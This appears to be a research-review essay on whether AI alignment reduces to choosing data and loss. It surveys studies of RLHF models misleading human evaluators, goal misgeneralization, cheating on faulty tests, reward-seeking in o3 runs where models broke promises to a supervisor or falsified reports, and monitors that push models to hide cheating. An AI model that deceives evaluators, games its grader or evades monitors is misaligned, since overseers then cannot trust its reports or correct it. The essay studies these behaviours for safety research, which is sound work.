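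Lian and colleagues found a similar gap between accuracy and usefulness in video reward models. Two of their models had accuracies of 77.6% and 78.3%, but a video generator scored 0.17 on motion quality when trained with the first and 0.33 when trained with the second. The loss for the second model also used pairs of equally good videos labelled as ties. This stopped the model from giving a few good videos very high scores, which the generator could otherwise have optimized for.

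They also report that their reward models improved more between 1 and 8 billion parameters than between 8 and 14 billion, though they give no figures. Based on the table of selections from 1,000 samples, we would expect this flattening once label errors dominate. The labels were imperfect, since five annotators had an agreement rate of 77% when they judged the same videos as pass or fail, and 55% when they compared two videos. But a fixed amount of training data would also produce diminishing returns, and one remark about three model sizes is not enough to decide between these explanations.

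The story experiments provide some direct evidence about the target gap. At the writer's peak in one setting, 94% of its stories began with the same line, and the gold judge still rated them highly. A different judge, with 235 billion parameters, compared the best stories from the two kinds of training in two settings. It preferred those from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is no better than chance. The larger judges certainly became better at passing on the gold judge's preferences, but it is much less clear that readers would like the resulting stories more.

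### When people do the judging

Measuring labellers' own errors requires human evaluators and a separate way to check whether they are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers, questions about long passages and programming problems. They applied RLHF to models with 7 billion parameters. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar answers and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, a rule that imitated how their evaluators checked code in a pilot study.

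Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged the models' outputs, without knowing which came from the trained model. Readers had 3 minutes per question and programmers 10 minutes per problem. Their approval rate rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after training, but the share of correct outputs barely changed.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
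|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, correctness improved and the models misled evaluators far less often.

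These results would be strong evidence that training can widen the distance between approval and truth, but a later review has cast serious doubt on them. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs in the code had made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They call their evidence partial, since they did not rerun everything, but they consider the bugs enough to threaten the conclusions. They also think the original paper gives little evidence about how much standard training, which uses feedback from paid annotators rather than users, teaches models to mislead.

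The study shows that people under time pressure often approve wrong answers, but not how much ordinary RLHF makes this worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related shift in a marketplace task, where an AI assistant advised users and researchers measured how much each kind of misleading statement harmed the users' decisions. Before RLHF, unverified claims and misleading but true statements did about the same harm. After RLHF, misleading but true statements did more harm and vague wording did less. Checking each statement for accuracy would not catch the misleading but true ones.

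Wen and colleagues found that, in programming, the two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgements, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two evaluators. The evaluators' judgements had a correlation of only 0.49 with actual correctness. A larger reward model trained on their approvals would have learned to predict approval even better, but approval was only a rough guide to whether the code worked.

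A larger reward model could avoid some of its labellers' errors if it had already learned the right answer in pretraining, but the larger models that Burns and colleagues trained on a smaller model's labels gained little in this way on preference data. Size helps more when the model judges from its own knowledge, as the mathematics judges of Kenton and colleagues did, though training eventually produced answers that fooled even the stronger judges.

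## Given enough capability, is alignment only a matter of choosing the data and the loss?

If large models can represent almost any training target, a developer might conclude that alignment now comes down to choosing the data and the loss. The argument runs as follows:

1. The class gap is negligible, because a large enough network can represent the training target or something very close to it.
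2. Training reaches the target, because enough data and computation make the estimation and optimization errors negligible too.
3. The model's behaviour therefore follows from the data and the loss. If it misbehaves, someone chose one of them badly.

The first premise is mostly right for large language models on ordinary tasks. The exceptions are goals that depend on inputs the model never receives and output formats too narrow to express the answer. Gradient descent cannot reach some targets that a network can represent, such as parity, but the tasks companies train on are evidently easier. Andrew Ng in effect accepted both premises when he described the code as basically a solved problem for many applications.

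Even with enough capability, alignment depends on more than the choice of data and loss, because these define a target only for the inputs that occur in training. A model can match that target exactly and still do almost anything on other inputs.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, start from a similar view. In their account, misalignment arises because a system learns from a proxy, made up of a loss function and a data distribution, that can differ from what people really want. A developer can get either part wrong. For example, a detector trained only on pictures of cows in grassy fields may learn to rely on the grass, which is a fault in the data even if the loss is right. In mathematics the gap between the proxy and the goal can disappear, because a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

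### What better data and rewards can fix

Some of the best evidence for the argument comes from OpenAI, whose researchers tested whether training on good behaviour in some situations carries over to others. They built a dataset of realistic conversations in fields such as health, education, science and law. Each conversation is designed to put a trait such as honesty, fairness, concern for human welfare or openness to correction under pressure, for example from competing incentives. The researchers trained a model on a small amount of this data with reinforcement learning, then ran more than 50 independent benchmarks of alignment and beneficial behaviour. The model did better on over 80% of them than a baseline trained with the same amount of computation.

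Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, repaired a misbehaving model by changing both the reward and the data. They were training Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit other models by questioning them to find a hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in their instructions. The first two rewards they tried scored one investigation at a time, and the auditor exploited both, by manufacturing alarming findings or by stating conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, which was harder to exploit. They also made half of the training cases models with nothing to find, because the auditor otherwise raised too many false alarms. The final auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. It scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, compared with 68.0 for the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6.

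The auditors were easier to repair than most systems because Rosu and Wang had planted the behaviours themselves and could tell when an auditor invented a finding. Both studies are good evidence that data and rewards strongly affect behaviour, but they don't show that these are the only things left to choose, as the argument assumes.

### Functions that agree in training and differ elsewhere

Suppose a model trains only on inputs x between 0 and 1, and the label is always x. The functions x and |x| both have zero loss. At x = −1 they give −1 and 1, and more data from the training range can't distinguish them. A model restricted to straight lines would have to give −1, because two points determine a line. A large network can represent both functions. Increasing scale therefore closes the class gap but also removes a restriction that would have determined the answer outside the training range,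 whether or not that answer was correct.

The best-known case in reinforcement learning comes from 2022 papers by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues. An agent in a video game was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent had learned to go right.

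This is *goal misgeneralization*, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) defines as competent pursuit of an unintended goal on inputs unlike those in training. In new levels, the coin agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but to the wrong place. If it had kept bumping into walls, it would simply have failed to generalize.

More varied data can fix this case. If the coin lies elsewhere in one level out of 50, an agent that always runs right misses 2% of the available reward, so the reward favors the other rule. But the developer first has to notice that the coin and the right-hand end always go together, which is easy in a video game but may not be in a corpus of billions of documents.

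Brown and Young studied what determines an agent's goal when the reward is consistent with more than one. Their agents searched 8-by-8 mazes for an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and earned 1 for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents then trained on a second object. After training, the researchers tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, 100 times for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. The main analysis covered 108 agents that had never trained in a maze with more than one object, so the reward had never ranked one object above another.

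The agents still had fairly consistent preferences. Scores given to each object based on some of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the other pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, so an agent trained to find red crosses would probably choose a black cross over a red ring. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for colours and shapes that were no longer rewarded. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences significantly.

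Reversing the order changes neither the set of mazes nor the reward for each maze, so these two things alone did not determine what the agents preferred. Brown and Young could still predict the agents' choices well by simulating how a few hidden quantities would change over training, even for kinds of training sequence that the method had not seen. Their agents are small networks in a toy world, but language models also train in several stages, and few developers could say what a different order would have produced.

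### Honest answers that taught cheating

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a model need not adopt reward as its goal. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and a model can learn behaviour that earns a lot of reward without representing reward at all. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet hardly anyone tries to have as many children as possible. On this view, a developer could reward only the right outcomes and still strengthen the wrong reasoning.

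In 2025 Turner suggested an experiment along these lines, and colleagues ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each task was a small programming problem with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one test required a function that finds the smallest of three numbers to return 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only with a special rule for those inputs, and the researchers counted adding one as cheating.

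The researchers instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to use special rules, and it cheated 28% of the time. From ten attempts at each problem, they kept only the solutions that a language model judged honest. They then read many of these and removed two or three that it had misjudged, which left 146. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions but deleted the encouragement to cheat from the prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than it had before training. When the researchers left the encouragement in the training prompts, cheating fell.

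The most likely explanation is that the solutions included the model's written reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one, the model considered building a workaround for the incorrect tests, then decided to write the correct program first. Because nothing in the training prompts called for this reasoning, the model learned to think about the tests unasked. The labels were therefore perfect only for the final answers. Several readers predicted that the effect would mostly vanish if the researchers trained on the answers alone, and the researchers agreed that this would be a valuable test.

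The direction of the effect also depended on the starting model. The same 146 solutions raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. The new habit of reasoning about cheating seems to matter more in a model that rarely thinks about it, while the honest endings seem to matter more in one that often cheats. In every model, though, deleting the encouragement led to more cheating than keeping it.

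The experiment is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because cheating never follows the plain prompt in the training data, so a model that reached the training target would never cheat on these problems. The trained models cheated because they fell short of that target, which is an estimation or optimization error. One reader expected much longer training to reduce the cheating, perhaps to zero. But real training also stops short of its target, and what a model learns along the way can then affect what it does. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

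### Models that work out what the grader wants

After training on many graded tasks, a model could learn to predict the grader's scores. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this *reward-seeking* from reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The boat that spun in circles in a racing game was hacking its reward without any concept of a grader. A model that considers rigging its tests, but refrains because a grader would probably catch it, is seeking reward even though it does what its designers wanted.

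Reward-seeking is hard to detect because it usually produces the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) compare it to the coin agent and to a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took each X-ray. To expose it, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of generated documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. For example, the grader might favour single quotation marks and users double ones. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader.

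The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences. When they described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it, so nobody could tell whom the models were following. To check the corrected method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to favour a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to favour users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

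They then applied the method to four stages of the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3, in a version without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew from the early stages to the late ones, whether the grader was in conflict with the users, the leadership or an invented EU law. The model's behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

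One test had higher stakes than quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the task. Some documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, and others described the reverse. The last column of the table gives the difference in log-odds, the researchers' usual measure, where the log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

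| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Without these documents, the late model broke its promise close to 87% of the time. When it learned from them that the grader rewards honesty, it became honest, even though the same documents described leaders who preferred a finished task. A similar gap appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report.

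Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests also followed the grader more. In the test of one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

The evidence for a general trend is mixed. In the o3 run, the increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests and smaller and less certain in the other two. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce reward-seeking, perhaps often, but it does not always do so.

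Where reward-seeking does occur, we can't infer good behaviour from low loss. If the grader is right on every training task, a reward-seeker gets the same reward as a model that does what its developers intend, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart. If the grader sometimes errs, the reward-seeker gets more. The same problem arises with the two reporters that might describe the diamond in the vault.

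Moving the coin, the remedy for the coin agent, is also less useful here. It works because running right then loses reward, but a model that correctly predicts the grader loses nothing on any new task the grader scores. This also limits what benchmarks can prove. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker may do well on alignment tests, so a high score cannot show whether a model would behave the same way with no grader present. OpenAI's result on more than 50 benchmarks is still good news, but it does not answer that question.

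### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can make a trait more common even if the reward never mentions it. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and polite answers succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If training copied answers in proportion to their success, the polite share would rise from 50% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 60%. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, gives the general rule for this kind of copying:

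change in the average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward.

Here the covariance is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the increase is again 0.10. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to the reinforcement learning of language models. It first uses a simulation small enough to calculate exactly, with a fixed reward function and varying correlations between a trait and the quality of an action. Traits with a positive correlation spread, and those with a negative correlation declined. The equation tracked these changes very well. The paper then tests the equation on small language models.

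Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework with a similar purpose, to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers report that tests on different training pipelines and models supported it.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study reward-seeking, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge. In each attempt at a task, the model either reasons about the grader or does not, and training makes the more successful kind of attempt more common. Suppose the model reasons about the grader in 1% of attempts, and those attempts succeed 10 percentage points more often. In a simplified version, each round of training adds that difference, 0.1, to the log-odds of such reasoning. The log-odds start at −4.6, so it would take 46 rounds for this reasoning to appear in half of all attempts.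 But the model also gets better at the task itself, and if that removes the advantage after 20 rounds, the share stops growing at about 7%.

Suppose the model trains on 100 tasks at once, and each task passes on a tenth of its push towards grader reasoning to every other task. The log-odds of grader reasoning then rise by 0.1 × (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 1.09 per round, and its share passes one half in the fifth round. Ordinary skills transfer less between tasks, so they do not catch up in time.

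This result requires that reasoning about the grader helps on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Nobody has shown that either holds for a leading model. Readers of *Physics of RL* objected that the toy model attaches no penalty to skills, and that arithmetic also transfers well, though it isn't a form of reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore strengthen honest general skills as much as attention to the grader. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic and proposes to test them on small language models.

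### Stretching the word "data"

A defender of the original argument can reply to most of these cases that prompts and context are also data. In the experiment with honest solutions, the researchers changed the data by deleting an instruction from the training prompts, and the behaviour changed too. Developers sometimes use the same effect in the opposite direction through *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt permits the cheating that a faulty grader would reward, so that the model does not learn to cheat against instructions. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly helps but can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

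The reply can also cover Brown and Young's results if the order of the training stages counts as data. Other research adds more factors. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* concerns the state of a model just before reinforcement learning begins, and one of its themes is that habits that are already common tend to get stronger. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that a reward function can only score what the model tries, so if a model never attempts an honest solution to some task, no reward can strengthen one.

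Chance may also matter, alongside the data and the loss. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, started 60 training runs from the same 2-billion-parameter model, with the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. The runs produced very different models. Some claimed to have feelings, one kind professed loyalty to the Party, and another wrote a jumble of hyphenated words. Half of the runs used a different question to ask for the reward, but runs with the same question also diverged. Zhong calls it a toy project. A fixed reward would probably keep runs much closer together, because a model that sets its own reward can reinforce whatever it happens to do by chance.

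Each addition to what counts as "data" makes the argument easier to defend but less useful. If "data" covers the prompts, the order of the stages, the starting model, the attempts the model makes and the random numbers, then the conclusion is only that training determines behaviour, which nobody doubts. The original conclusion gave practical but false advice, that a developer who checks the labels and the loss has checked everything that can go wrong.

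The stretched version still leaves out the choice of which parameters training may change. Developers often run an automatic monitor during reinforcement learning and penalise any attempt it flags as cheating. The penalty changes the loss and can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) let the model learn from the flagged attempts instead, but confined the resulting changes to a designated set of parameters, which they removed after training. This could prevent cheating, including kinds the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They tried it only on small models with simple monitors. If it works more widely, developers could train on the same tasks with the same monitor and get a more honest or less honest model, depending on which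 parameters they allow to change.

### Many proxies instead of one

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua keep the idea that developers should work on the data and the loss, but replace the single objective with many. Their main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. Suppose that on ordinary roads, model A has a loss of 1.00 and model B a loss of 1.01. In one situation in 10,000, there is an obstacle ahead and people steer around it. Model A gives that manoeuvre a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69, while model B gives it 99%, for a loss of 0.01. The average loss is about 1.000 for A and 1.010 for B, so a developer who compares averages picks model A, even though it hits half the obstacles.

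In their framework, which they call Aligned-PAC learning, each requirement has its own loss ℓ, its own distribution of situations D and its own threshold τ, the highest average loss that is still acceptable. The developer then looks for the model h that minimises

P[ average of ℓ(h, x) over D > τ ],

which is the probability that h fails a requirement drawn at random from the whole population of requirements. One requirement might be an imitation loss below 1.05 on ordinary roads. Another might be a collision rate of at most 1% in a set of situations made up entirely of hazards. Model B passes both, and model A fails the second. Once a model has met the first requirement, predicting ordinary driving even better earns it nothing, so it cannot make up for collisions.

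Developers usually test a model on examples it has not seen, scored by the training loss. Under this framework, they also hold back whole requirements and check whether a model that meets the training requirements meets these too. This tests more directly for the coin agent's kind of mistake, provided that some of the held-back requirements cover cases where the coin is elsewhere.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how much testing is enough to estimate the *misalignment gap*, which is the average violation over the whole population of requirements minus the average over the training requirements. They score each violation by the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds its threshold, with all losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. To estimate the gap within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to test 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements with 1/ε examples each, and the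 same amount again on the training requirements. For δ = 0.05, an ε of 0.1 takes 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 examples in total, and an ε of 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. A more elaborate estimator needs fewer examples. The guarantee holds for a model of any size, as long as the developer finishes training before the test.

The number of examples per requirement matters because small samples exaggerate violations. Suppose each example is equally likely to have a loss of 0 or 1, and the threshold is exactly 0.5, so the model meets the requirement. With ten examples, the average loss will often exceed 0.5 and count as a violation, while averages below 0.5 count as zero. The expected score is 1/80 when it should be 0, and testing more requirements would not remove this bias.

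All of this depends on the population of requirements, which people have to write. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say it remains an open challenge to choose requirements that faithfully capture our intentions and to understand when success on some requirements extends to others. If a hospital based all its requirements on spending data, with a separate one for each clinic and age group, a model could meet every requirement and still overlook patients whose illness doesn't show up in their bills.

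The guarantee also covers only the kinds of situation the test examples come from. If these all look like tests, a reward-seeker could meet every requirement and still behave differently in ordinary use. In principle, a developer could add a requirement to address this by training copies of the model on conflicting documents about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, and limiting how much the copies' behaviour may differ.
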